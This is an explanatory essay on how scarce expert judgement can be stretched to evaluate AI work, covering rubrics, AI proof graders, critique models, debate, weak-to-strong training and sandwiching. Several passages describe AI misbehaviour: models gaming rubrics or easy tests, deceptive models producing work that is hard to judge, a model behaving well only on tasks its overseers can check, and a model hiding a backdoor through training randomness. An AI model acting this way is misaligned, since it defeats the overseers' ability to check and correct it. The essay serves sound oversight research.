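Formal proof can't check advice to the parent of a feverish child, because no formal statement defines good advice. A rubric can still save expert time, because once experts have written it, a model or a less expensive person can check every output against it. If a rubric takes *w* hours to write and an expert needs *t* hours to judge one output, the rubric saves time after *w*/*t* outputs. A doctor who spends two hours writing criteria for a question, and would otherwise need ten minutes to judge each answer, breaks even at 12 answers. Over 1,000 answers, the two hours average about seven seconds per answer.

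OpenAI used this approach for HealthBench, a test of medical conversations that it released in 2025. It recruited 262 physicians who had practised in 60 countries, and they wrote 48,562 criteria for 5,000 conversations, or about ten each. Every criterion carries points, which are negative for harmful content. A model decides which criteria a reply meets, and the score is

$$\frac{\text{points for the criteria met}}{\text{total of the positive points available}}$$

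OpenAI compared the grading model with physicians on some of the criteria and found that it agreed with them about as well as physicians agreed with one another. Physicians often disagreed, so this is a modest standard, but it is the right one for judging whether the model can replace a single physician's reading.

PaperBench, another OpenAI test from 2025, applies the idea to research. AI agents must reproduce the results of 20 machine-learning papers from scratch. The papers' authors helped write the rubrics, which divide the work into 8,316 pass-or-fail items, an average of 416 per paper. Grading one attempt by hand can take an expert tens of hours. The best AI grader in the original study scored 0.83 against human graders, where 1 is perfect agreement. A paper's authors are its best-qualified judges and are hard to hire again, so it makes sense to record their judgement in a rubric that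 can be used to grade every later agent.

Both tests suit rubrics because experts could say in advance what a good output contains. PaperBench's rubrics, for example, cover experiments whose results were already known. Someone writing criteria for an unsolved problem does not know which approach will lead to a correct answer, and a rubric based on one approach may penalise a better one.

Rubrics also become less reliable when developers train models against them. Suppose a rubric for the fever question gives 7 points for asking the child's age and 10 for telling the parent to get urgent help if the child is hard to wake, and takes off 8 for recommending aspirin. A reply that does the first two and avoids the third scores 17 out of 17, even if it also gives a dangerous dose of another medicine. This might happen occasionally on a test. In training, the rubric doesn't penalize wrong doses,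 so they will become more common if some habit that raises the score also leads to them. Wen and colleagues' programming model exploited its two easy tests in the same way.

Experts can close such gaps by reading high-scoring outputs and adding criteria, but they have to keep doing so as the model changes. They can therefore reuse a rubric unchanged only while outputs resemble the ones they had in mind when they wrote it.

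### Graders that pass flawed proofs

A developer can also skip the detailed criteria and ask a model whether an output is right. *QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026) tested how well this works for advanced undergraduate and first-year graduate mathematics. Five models attempted 272 problems and produced over 1,300 proofs. The researchers recruited 48 experts, matched them to problems in areas where they had published, and assigned two to each problem where possible. The experts spent more than 1,000 hours grading. Seven models then graded the same proofs.

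| Judge | Share of all proofs passed | Share of flawed proofs passed |
|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 67.7% | Used as the reference |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 74.1% | 38.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72.2% | 39.6% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 90.2% | 74.8% |

The overall pass rates of GPT-5.2 Pro and DeepSeek-V3 look close to the experts' because the sound proofs they rejected partly offset the flawed proofs they passed. These figures imply that GPT-5.2 Pro also rejected about 9% of the sound proofs. Out of 1,000 proofs, it would pass about 618 sound ones and 123 flawed ones, so 17% of the proofs it approved would be wrong. That is lower than the 32% in the original set, but still too high to treat its approval as equivalent to an expert's.

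The same grader's approvals are less reliable when fewer of the proofs are sound. If only one proof in ten were sound and the error rates stayed the same, it would pass about 91 sound proofs and 342 flawed ones, so nearly 80% of its approvals would be wrong. Attempts at hard research problems are likely to contain a similarly low share of sound proofs.

More detailed instructions did not help much. The experts refined two rubrics for each problem, one based on general soundness and another that penalised advanced theorems used without derivation. GPT-5.2 Pro's scores correlated with the experts' at 0.69 under the first and 0.67 under the second. Gonzalez and colleagues conclude that better prompts alone won't fix the graders. Even with a rubric that lists circular reasoning as an error, a grader still has to recognise it.

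The AI graders tended to be too generous in combinatorics, where a proof often has to construct something new, and several were too harsh in complex analysis, where experts accept routine steps that a textbook would spell out. Two of the weaker graders gave somewhat higher scores to proofs with more mathematical typesetting. All seven models now have stronger successors, so the error rates are probably out of date, but a developer would need new expert verdicts to know by how much.

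### Checking a proof in small blocks

One way to improve an AI grader is to give it less to read at a time. In *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026) have a model rewrite a proof as a series of short blocks in ordinary mathematical language, each with its assumptions, conclusion and argument. The model then checks each block separately, taking the results of earlier blocks as given, and finally decides whether the objections it has collected are serious. The structure resembles a Lean proof, but a model checks the blocks instead of Lean's kernel, so passing does not guarantee that the proof is correct.

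In one olympiad proof, an early lemma showed that a set cannot contain both a number *d* and its negative. A later lemma used this as if it meant that all the nonzero numbers in the set had the same sign. The set {1, −2} satisfies the first claim but not the second. A reader in the middle of a long proof might miss the change, but it is easier to see when the two statements are side by side, and the block checker caught it.

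The researchers repeat the whole process several times and accept a proof only if every run accepts it. If each run independently finds a given error with probability *q*, then *k* runs find it with probability 1 − (1 − *q*)<sup>*k*</sup>. If *q* is one half, eight runs would find the error 99.6% of the time. But if each run also had a 5% chance of rejecting a sound proof, eight runs would reject about a third of the sound proofs. Repetition also doesn't help with an error that the model can't detect in any run.

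Barkallah and colleagues tested the block method on three collections. The first has 200 AI-written competition proofs with a verdict on every step. The second has 100 research papers whose authors had disclosed 109 errors. The third, which they built from First Proof's June 2026 referee reports, has 16 proofs with 24 errors that the referees had marked. At the same rate of correct objections, the block method found more of the known errors in all three collections than the same kind of model did by reading the proofs directly. On the competition proofs, both methods eventually found about 90% of the faulty steps, so the block method's advantage there was mostly fewer false alarms. On the longer research papers, it also found clearly more errors.

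The First Proof collection is the most relevant to frontier work and also the smallest. It has only 24 errors, so finding two more or two fewer changes the detection rate by eight percentage points. Mohammed Abouzaid, one of First Proof's organisers, helped design the method. His expertise is useful, but his involvement makes an outside replication desirable. Building even this small test took the referees two days at Harvard, because nobody else could have located the errors.

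### From 700 problems to 13 answers

An AI grader that is too lenient to replace expert judgment can still filter what experts read. In early 2026 Google DeepMind reported a review of 700 Erdős problems that a public website listed as open. Its Gemini-based system attempted each problem and checked its own answers in ordinary language, and mathematicians then judged the answers that passed.

| Stage | Number left |
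|---|---|
| Problems listed as open | 700 |
| Candidate answers after the model's own checks | 212 |
| Candidates on which mathematicians reached a clear verdict | 200 |
| Mathematically correct answers | 63 |
| Correct answers to the question Erdős meant | 13 |
| Answers that appeared to be new | 5 |

The filter removed about 70% of the attempts before mathematicians read them. Even so, 137 of the 200 candidates they judged (68.5%) were wrong, as would be expected when a lenient grader screens mostly bad proofs.

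Another 50 answers were correct but missed the point, usually because the problem as written allowed a trivial solution that Erdős would not have wanted. A Lean check would have passed these too if the formal statement had copied the flaw. Spotting them took someone who understood why the question was interesting. Of the 13 useful answers, eight were already in the literature. Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?* reports that in one case, Gemini found a passing remark in a 1981 paper that unknowingly solved problem 1089. By February, AI tools had helped to get about 100 Erdős problems marked as solved, mostly through this kind of literature search.

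Nobody knows how many of the 488 problems the filter removed had been answered correctly. For a team looking for discoveries, a missed answer is only a lost opportunity. But a developer who wants to measure how good a model is would also have to send experts a random sample of the rejected answers.

### Outside mathematics

Formal proof works best in mathematics and theoretical computer science, where the question can be a formal statement. It can also be used on software. Engineers have proved that seL4, a small operating-system kernel, behaves as its specification requires, but somebody has to write the specification. For the company website that checked permissions once an hour, a proof would have exposed the problem only if someone had written down that dismissed employees must lose access at once, which the maintainers had never needed to say. In biology, a computer can verify a calculation,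 but a proof can't show whether an enzyme edits genes.

Rubrics cover more of medicine, law and finance, where similar tasks recur and many professionals could write the criteria. They also suit scientific work with a known result, such as replicating a published experiment. They work poorly for one-off judgements. A rubric for security reports to curl could include a criterion for whether an attacker controls the input, but judging that for a particular report requires someone who knows how people use the program, and the next report will concern different code.

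AI graders can assess more kinds of work than formal proof or rubrics can, but their accuracy is the least certain of the three. Most of the evidence above comes from mathematics, where a reader who knows enough can find an error on the page. In biology, neither an AI grader nor a human referee can confirm a paper's claim if the decisive experiment hasn't been done. An AI grader can still reject papers with missing controls or wrong arithmetic, which leaves specialists with fewer to read. In software, it can also run the program and write new tests, which gives it evidence that a reader of prose proofs lacks. Code is therefore probably the most promising field for AI graders outside mathematics, except when finding a fault in a change requires knowledge that only the maintainers have.

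## How far can scalable oversight stretch scarce experts?

Unlike an AI grader, which replaces the person judging an output, scalable oversight uses AI to reduce that person's work. An expert might then check only one disputed step of a proof, or someone less qualified might check it instead. These methods mostly assume that judging work, at least with help, is easier than producing it.

### Is judging easier than producing?

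In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022), written while he worked at OpenAI, Jan Leike gave his fullest defence of the premise that evaluating work is easier than doing it. He points out that shoppers can compare smartphones without being able to build one, and that employers spend far less time assessing their staff than the staff spend working. His main evidence about research comes from the NeurIPS conference, where a paper takes over 1,000 hours to write and four reviewers spend about 12 hours on it between them. Even so, two committees reviewing the same papers agree on 77% of decisions to accept or reject.

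As calculated earlier, these committees' rate of agreement is closer to chance than to perfect agreement, because the conference rejects most papers. Reviewers can also agree about a paper without finding its errors.

Jason Wei, an AI researcher, gives another example in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*. A website like Instagram takes a team of engineers years to write, but checking that it works is quick. A quick check only catches faults that a visitor can see, though. The company website that looked up permissions once an hour would have passed, because it would have seemed to work even to the employees it should have locked out.

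John Wentworth, who also researches AI alignment, thinks such hidden faults are normal. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), he says that if he studied a random object in his house closely, he would usually find that it could have been made better at little extra cost. Manufacturers have little reason to fix faults that buyers don't notice. He expects AI's work to have the same kind of faults because "the delegator's incompetence is a major bottleneck to delegation". One example in the discussion under his post is a paper about what causes inflammation after skull surgery. A reader can check it for invented data or bad statistics, but the paper alone doesn't contain enough information to show whether the result is right.

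Both men's examples can be true, because spotting a refrigerator's faults may be hard but still easier than building a better one. Even when judging is easier than producing, though, a judge whose feedback trains a model has to catch the fault in the time available.

In *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?*, Wentworth (johnswentworth, 2023) said that people usually outsource successfully when they could have done the work themselves or are buying something standard. Experts also keep up standards in their own field, since doctors can often recognise bad medicine that patients can't. Jonathan Paulson replied that Apple's Tim Cook could not design an iPhone alone, and that the AI researchers who would use a model's ideas already judge papers from other laboratories. Wentworth also described his uncle, who runs a septic business and paid for a customer-tracking app that turned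 out slow and buggy. The uncle could see that the app was bad but could not have told in advance which developers were competent.

The two sides disagree mainly about whether people who lack expertise can judge expert work. Leike's NeurIPS reviewers are researchers, and Wentworth accepts that doctors can judge other doctors. By Leike's figures, reviewing a paper takes about one eightieth of the time needed to write it, which saves a lot of expert time but still requires experts.

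Leike also lists cases where the premise may fail. A deceptive model could produce work that is much harder to judge than honest work. If reviewers must check code before it is safe to run, he thinks rewriting it from scratch could be easier than finding a hidden flaw.

### Models that point out flaws

The simplest form of help is a critique, in which a model lists possible faults and a person decides which are real. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) tested this on summaries of stories, news and encyclopaedia articles. People who saw a model's critiques found about 50% more flaws than people working alone. In summaries that someone had written to mislead, people with critiques found the intended flaw 50% more often.

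Most of the flaws that assisted people reported came directly from the model, which supplied about as many as unassisted people found on their own. If the total rose by half, assisted people must have found only about half as many flaws themselves as unassisted people did. The help therefore replaced some human searching as well as adding to it, which matters if the model misses a kind of flaw that people would have found.

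Models may also detect flaws without reporting them. Saunders and colleagues compared a model's ability to detect that an answer was flawed with its ability to describe the flaw. They found no clear sign that the gap between the two narrowed in larger models. Leike called the gap surprisingly small but worried that it did not shrink.

OpenAI moved to a harder task two years later. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained CriticGPT, a model based on GPT-4, to criticise code. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written, described each bug, and then ranked several critiques of the altered code. The researchers asked them to check that an existing critic missed each bug at least once in three attempts.

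Planting bugs is an efficient way to get a qualified judge. A programmer who has just planted a bug knows where it is and can tell whether a critique found it, even if they would have missed it in someone else's code. The method doesn't help with faults that nobody involved knows how to create.

The human reviewers in the study reported a median of five years' experience with Python and took about 50 minutes per example. On errors that ChatGPT had made by itself, contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to the human ones 63% of the time. CriticGPT also found hundreds of errors in training data that people had rated "flawless". McAleese and colleagues think the human reviewers did worse mainly because they wrote shorter reviews, but also because they sometimes lacked knowledge of, for example, a particular Python library. The researchers don't claim that CriticGPT would beat the best available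 people.

CriticGPT also invented bugs. Reviewers who edited its critiques caught about as many real bugs as the model did alone and reported fewer invented ones. A person still had to review every example, so the method improved each judgement but didn't reduce the number needed. It saves time only when confirming a fault is much faster than finding it and false alarms are rare. If a maintainer needs five minutes to check each report and four out of five reports are false, the maintainer spends 25 minutes per real bug.

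Finding more flaws doesn't necessarily lead to a better verdict. Leike described a follow-up in 2024 in which people judged whether a program was correct without running it. Those with a critic did slightly better on average, but the difference could have been due to chance. He hoped a stronger model would show a clearer effect.

The same talk covered an attempt to make models' work easier to check. OpenAI trained one model to solve primary-school arithmetic problems correctly, another to write convincing wrong solutions, and a smaller one to tell the correct solutions from the wrong ones. As training went on, people with 45 seconds per solution judged the first model's work more accurately and quickly. When OpenAI trained a model only to get the right answer, people became worse at judging its solutions. The first model was less capable than it could have been, so developers may have to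 give up some performance to get work that people can check. The method needed problems with known answers, and nobody has shown that it makes a research proof readable to a non-specialist.

These results date from 2022 to 2024 and are a poor guide to how many faults a current model would find. They are more useful for showing what work remains for people. Curl's maintainers received one email listing 45 vulnerabilities claimed by Anthropic's free scanner, and someone who knew curl had to decide which ones were real.

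Leike proposes repeating the process for harder tasks. In his 2023 talk, he put tasks that people can judge unaided on level one, tasks they can judge with an assistant trained on level-one tasks on level two, and so on. For instance, proving that a bug report is correct might require a complicated test, which a second assistant could help check. He admits that nobody knows how to tell which level a task is on. A model might work out a task's level before its overseers do, and then behave well only on tasks they can check.

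### Two models argue before a judge

At that talk, an audience member said he often hears physicists make claims about quantum gravity that he can't follow, so he gets two of them to argue with each other. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed a similar training method in *AI Safety via Debate* (2018). Two models defend different answers, a person picks the winner, and training rewards that model. The hope is that lies are harder to defend than the truth when an equally capable opponent is looking for weak points.

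In theory, debate between AI models could save a great deal of expert time. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras consider answers that would take a long series of human judgements to work out in full. They prove that, in the basic case, a debate can settle such an answer with a small, fixed number of judgements, however long the series. Their protocols also keep the honest model's work manageable even if the dishonest model can do vastly more computing. In the 2018 version of debate, the honest model might have needed an infeasible amount of computing.

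A simplified example shows how so few judgements can be enough. Suppose a model presents a million steps as correct, and an opposing model disputes one of them. The first model gives its result at the halfway point, and the opponent picks the half with the alleged mistake. They repeat this with the chosen half until, after 20 rounds, only one step is left for a person to judge.

For debate to work, the opponent has to be able to find the mistake, and the human judge has to assess the last step correctly. One of First Proof's rejected solutions treated a theorem as if it held everywhere when it held only *almost* everywhere. A debate could have directed a judge straight to that sentence. The judge would still have needed to know the theorem or how to look it up, but the check might have taken minutes instead of hours.

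A dishonest model can also make its mistake too hard for anyone to find. It might divide a false claim into 1,000 plausible parts, at least one of which must be false, without being able to identify which one. If an honest opponent can't find the false part either, it can't show the judge an error. The judge can't infer dishonesty from the number of parts, because true arguments can also have 1,000.

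The same three researchers addressed this in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025). One model, the prover, divides the claim into parts. The other, the estimator, only has to give each part a probability. It could give all 1,000 parts a probability of 99.9%. If they are independent, the chance that all of them are true is then

$$0.999^{1000} \approx 0.37$$

The estimator has cast doubt on the whole claim without finding the mistake. To continue, the prover has to pick a part whose probability it disputes, and the two argue about that part in the same way.

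However, the same estimates would cast doubt on a true argument with 1,000 essential steps. The guarantee therefore requires arguments whose conclusions still hold when the probabilities of their parts change slightly. An argument based on several independent lines of evidence may meet this condition, but a long proof in which every step is necessary may not.

Early experiments with human judges mostly used questions about stories. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Michael and colleagues asked people who had read a story to argue before judges who had not. Judges chose the right answer 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after hearing from one adviser, who might be arguing for the wrong answer. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan and colleagues used language models as debaters, and human judges were right 88% of the time,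 compared with 60% without help.

These gains are large, but the judges were missing the text of the story rather than expertise. A debater could often settle a point by quoting the story, which any judge could understand. Quoting a paper on operator algebras would not settle a point for a non-mathematician. McAleese and colleagues called the use of short science-fiction stories a valuable "toy setting" for early research.

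Marro and colleagues tried a related approach on mathematics in 2026. Eight models each wrote one question in each of 44 areas, 352 in total, and every model answered the others' questions. The model that wrote a question could claim that an answer contained an error, and the two models could then argue for up to five turns each. Other models voted on the claim, and a person decided it only if the vote was not unanimous.

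The human judges spent about 90 hours on 2,464 answers, or just over two minutes per answer. They had master's degrees or doctorates in mathematics or computer science, and they could skip questions outside their competence and use language models for help. First Proof's referees needed roughly four to six hours per report. The comparison exaggerates the saving because First Proof's problems were research questions, but judging only disputed claims does take less time than reading everything.

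An answer passed if nobody proved it wrong, which is a weaker standard than being right. Another model checked 3,779 pairs of surviving answers to the same question and found 160 pairs that contradicted each other. At least one answer in each of those pairs must have been wrong, unless the question was faulty. The share of contradictory pairs was 14–18% when GPT-3.5, an old model, was involved and close to zero for pairs of frontier models. Stronger models may have made fewer undetected errors, but this check misses cases where both models make the same error.

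### A strong model with a weak teacher

The methods above help a person judge better. A developer could instead accept flawed judgements and hope the model learns what the judges meant rather than copying their mistakes. Burns and colleagues at OpenAI tested this in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), with a small model standing in for the human judge. They trained the small model on correct answers, had it label new examples, and trained a much larger model on those labels. They compared this larger model with the same model trained on correct answers.

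They measured success by the share of the gap that the large model recovered:

$$\frac{\text{student's accuracy} - \text{teacher's accuracy}}{\text{accuracy with correct labels} - \text{teacher's accuracy}}$$

If the teacher scores 60%, the student 70%, and the large model would have scored 80% with correct labels, the student has recovered half of the gap.

Students clearly outperformed their teachers on standard language tasks. But Leike says they gained very little when predicting which chatbot reply people would prefer, which is a reward model's job. He saw this as some evidence that ordinary RLHF will not scale to models that exceed their human judges, though he warned that people differ from the small teacher models.

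Weak-to-strong training would save more expert time than any other method here if it worked well on hard tasks, because nobody would have to judge the strong model's outputs during training. But the tests can't show how well it would work when human judges share a misconception, because people and small models make different mistakes. A small model may miss a gap in a proof because it lost track of a symbol, while a person may miss it because the proof is confidently written. Developers would also need correct answers to at least some hard tasks to find out whether the strong model had surpassed its weak supervisor.

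### Experts who only rule answers out

Some problems cross several specialities, so no single expert can settle them. A cardiologist, for example, may not know what is wrong with a patient but may be able to rule out heart disease. In *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) show how to estimate a model's accuracy when experts only rule out wrong answers.

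Suppose a model diagnoses 400 patients, and each case has four possible diagnoses, one from each of four specialities. For each patient, the developer picks one of the four specialists at random and asks whether the disease belongs to their field. On average, 100 will say yes, which identifies the correct diagnosis, and 300 will say no. If the model chose the rejected diagnosis in 30 of those 300 cases, it avoided a known wrong answer 90% of the time.

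That doesn't make it 90% accurate, because a wrong diagnosis matches the rejected one only a third of the time. The 30 visible mistakes therefore suggest about 90 mistakes in all, and an accuracy of 70%. In general, with *K* options and a share *q* of cases in which the model avoids the rejected option,

$$\text{accuracy} = (K-1)q - (K-2)$$

Here that is 3 × 0.9 − 2 = 0.7.

Rejections contain less information than full answers, so the developer needs more of them. To estimate accuracy *A* as precisely as one full answer per case would, the number of cases has to grow by a factor of

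$$1 + \frac{K-2}{A}$$

The table gives this factor for a few cases.

| Options per question | Model's accuracy | Rejections needed to replace one full answer |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 90% | 3.2 |
| 4 | 70% | 3.9 |
| 4 | 20% | 11 |
| 16 | 90% | 17 |
| 16 | 20% | 71 |

The last row resembles one of the team's own tests, in which a model sorted Japanese financial reports into 16 industries and got roughly a fifth right. The method works best when there are few options and the model is usually right, so it is less suited to frontier tasks on which models mostly fail.

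Specialists' mistakes also affect the accuracy estimate more than they would with full answers. If wrong rejections moved *q* by two percentage points, the estimated accuracy would move by six points with four options and by 30 with 16. Yin and colleagues did not measure how often real specialists make such mistakes, because they generated the rejections from known answers. They acknowledge that the method would need changes if experts were biased or uncertain.

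They also used the estimates to choose between designs for AI agents. The resulting agents beat hand-designed ones on science questions, mathematics problems and medical abstracts, so developers can use rejections to improve agents as well as to measure improvement.

The team recognises that the method may not fit open-ended work. A research proof, for example, doesn't come with four possible answers. The team suggests using the method to locate a bug in a large system, where the engineers responsible for each component could say whether the fault is in theirs. This would divide the work among people who each know part of the program, but it wouldn't help curl much, because only a handful of people know curl well enough to judge.

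### Tests that need an expert's answer

A developer has to compare a method's verdicts with the truth to find out whether it works. Ajeya Cotra proposed a way to do this in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (2021). The developer picks a task on which a model knows more than ordinary people but less than experts, then tests whether ordinary people using the model can match the experts. The method is called sandwiching because the model's abilities lie between those of the two groups.

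Samuel Bowman and colleagues at Anthropic ran an early test of scalable oversight in 2022, using exam questions and long passages that people had little time to read. Participants who discussed the questions with an unreliable chatbot did better than both the chatbot alone and people working without it. Today's models would answer most of the exam questions without help, so a new test needs harder questions and experts who can answer them.

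Sandwiching stops working on the tasks where it is most needed, because it requires an expert verdict for comparison. Suppose a non-specialist with an AI assistant approves a proof on a topic with 17 specialists. If one of the specialists reads the proof, the developer learns whether the method worked on that proof. If none of them has time or can follow it, the developer has no expert verdict to compare with the non-specialist's. The developer could assume that a method that worked on easier proofs will also work on this one, but checking that assumption requires the missing expert verdict.

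Planted flaws avoid part of the problem, and Leike wants to train models to make them as subtle and serious as possible. But an assistant might catch these flaws just by recognising how a model writes when asked to insert a mistake. *FindTheFlaws* (2025) provides annotated errors for this kind of research.

Another limit is that the CriticGPT study's two test sets left out the bugs a developer most needs to know about, which are natural bugs that no reviewer has noticed. One set contained bugs that contractors had inserted, and the other contained bugs that an earlier reviewer had noticed. McAleese and colleagues point out that the bugs in the second set were more natural but usually easier to spot, because a person had already caught each one.

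### Three hundred checks for a one per cent claim

Suppose experts check *n* verdicts from an assisted judge and find no mistakes. If the true error rate were *p*, the chance of seeing no mistakes would be (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>, or roughly *e*<sup>−*pn*</sup>. This falls below 5% once *pn* exceeds 3. The developer can therefore say with 95% confidence that

$$p < \frac{3}{n}$$

The next table shows how many expert-checked items different claims need and how long those items would take at the two rates estimated from First Proof's second batch.

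| Claimed error rate | Items without a mistake | Expert-days at 0.65 items a day | Expert-days at 0.26 items a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10% | 30 | 46 | 115 |
| Under 5% | 60 | 92 | 231 |
| Under 1% | 300 | 460 | 1,150 |
| Under 0.1% | 3,000 | 4,600 | 11,500 |

A large developer could support a claim that the error rate is under 1%, since thirty suitable referees could check 300 short proofs in about three weeks at the faster rate. But finding a single mistake would raise the bound from 1% to about 1.6%, and the developer would then need a sample of around 475 to bring it back to 1%. The result would also apply only to the kind of proof in the sample. Experts would have to check a new sample if training changed how the model writes, or if the developer wanted to use the method in another field.

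The rule also assumes that the experts are always right. If they overlook half of the assisted judge's mistakes, 300 clean checks support a claim of an error rate under 2%, and the developer needs 600 to claim under 1%. Experts who are wrong for unrelated reasons make the judge look worse than it is. If 2% of the reference judgements are wrong, a perfect judge will seem to make about six mistakes in 300, and the upper bound on its error rate rises to about 4%. The developer can ask more experts to look at those six cases. But nobody will recheck a case where the expert and the assisted judge made the same mistake, because they agreed.

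Errors in reference material can be far more common than 2%, even when specialists prepared it. FrontierMath is a collection of very hard mathematics problems with answers that a program can check. Mathematicians wrote and reviewed the problems, and developers had already used them to compare leading models before errors were corrected in June 2026. The corrected version, published by Epoch AI, which developed and maintains FrontierMath, addressed errors in 42% of the problems, though not every error in a problem makes its stored answer wrong.

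More capable models can help find errors in stored answers by disagreeing with them, as they did for Humanity's Last Exam. Someone qualified still has to settle each disagreement, so better models may increase the demand for expert judgements for a while.

### Who judges automated alignment research?

Leike wants scalable oversight mainly so that AI systems can do alignment research, which aims to make AI systems behave as people intend. People would then judge the research instead of producing it. He thinks oversight only has to work well enough for people to use the research of systems slightly more capable than themselves. Those systems could then help oversee the next ones. He doesn't expect oversight to work for every future model.

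When a developer announces that AI agents have made progress on alignment, it matters who judged the results. If agents improve a training method's score on a test with known answers, a program can measure the gain, and people need to check only that the test is sound and that the agents did not exploit a flaw in it. A new argument for why a model can be trusted has no such score. Some parts of alignment research seem easier to evaluate than others, and this difference is the main subject of *Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment*.

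Leike thinks alignment research as a whole is easier to evaluate than to produce. If it weren't, he argues, human researchers would have the same problem, since someone who solved alignment could not convince anyone else. This is a good argument against singling out AI, but it doesn't show that enough people can evaluate the work, or that they can do it as fast as thousands of agents produce it. Wentworth thinks people have to learn more about alignment themselves, which takes years, like any other way of training experts. He expects their ability to delegate the work to grow with their understanding of it.

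The two AI-written papers in Kirgis and colleagues' study had obvious faults. Alignment research could contain flaws that are much harder to see, particularly if the system that produced it was trying to influence its successors. Leike gives the example of a model that hides a backdoor (a secret way to trigger certain behaviour) in another model just by controlling the random numbers used in training. An experienced engineer unfamiliar with this trick could read all the training code and approve it. A second AI system could warn the engineer to replace the source of random numbers, but only if it recognised the trick and did not conceal it.
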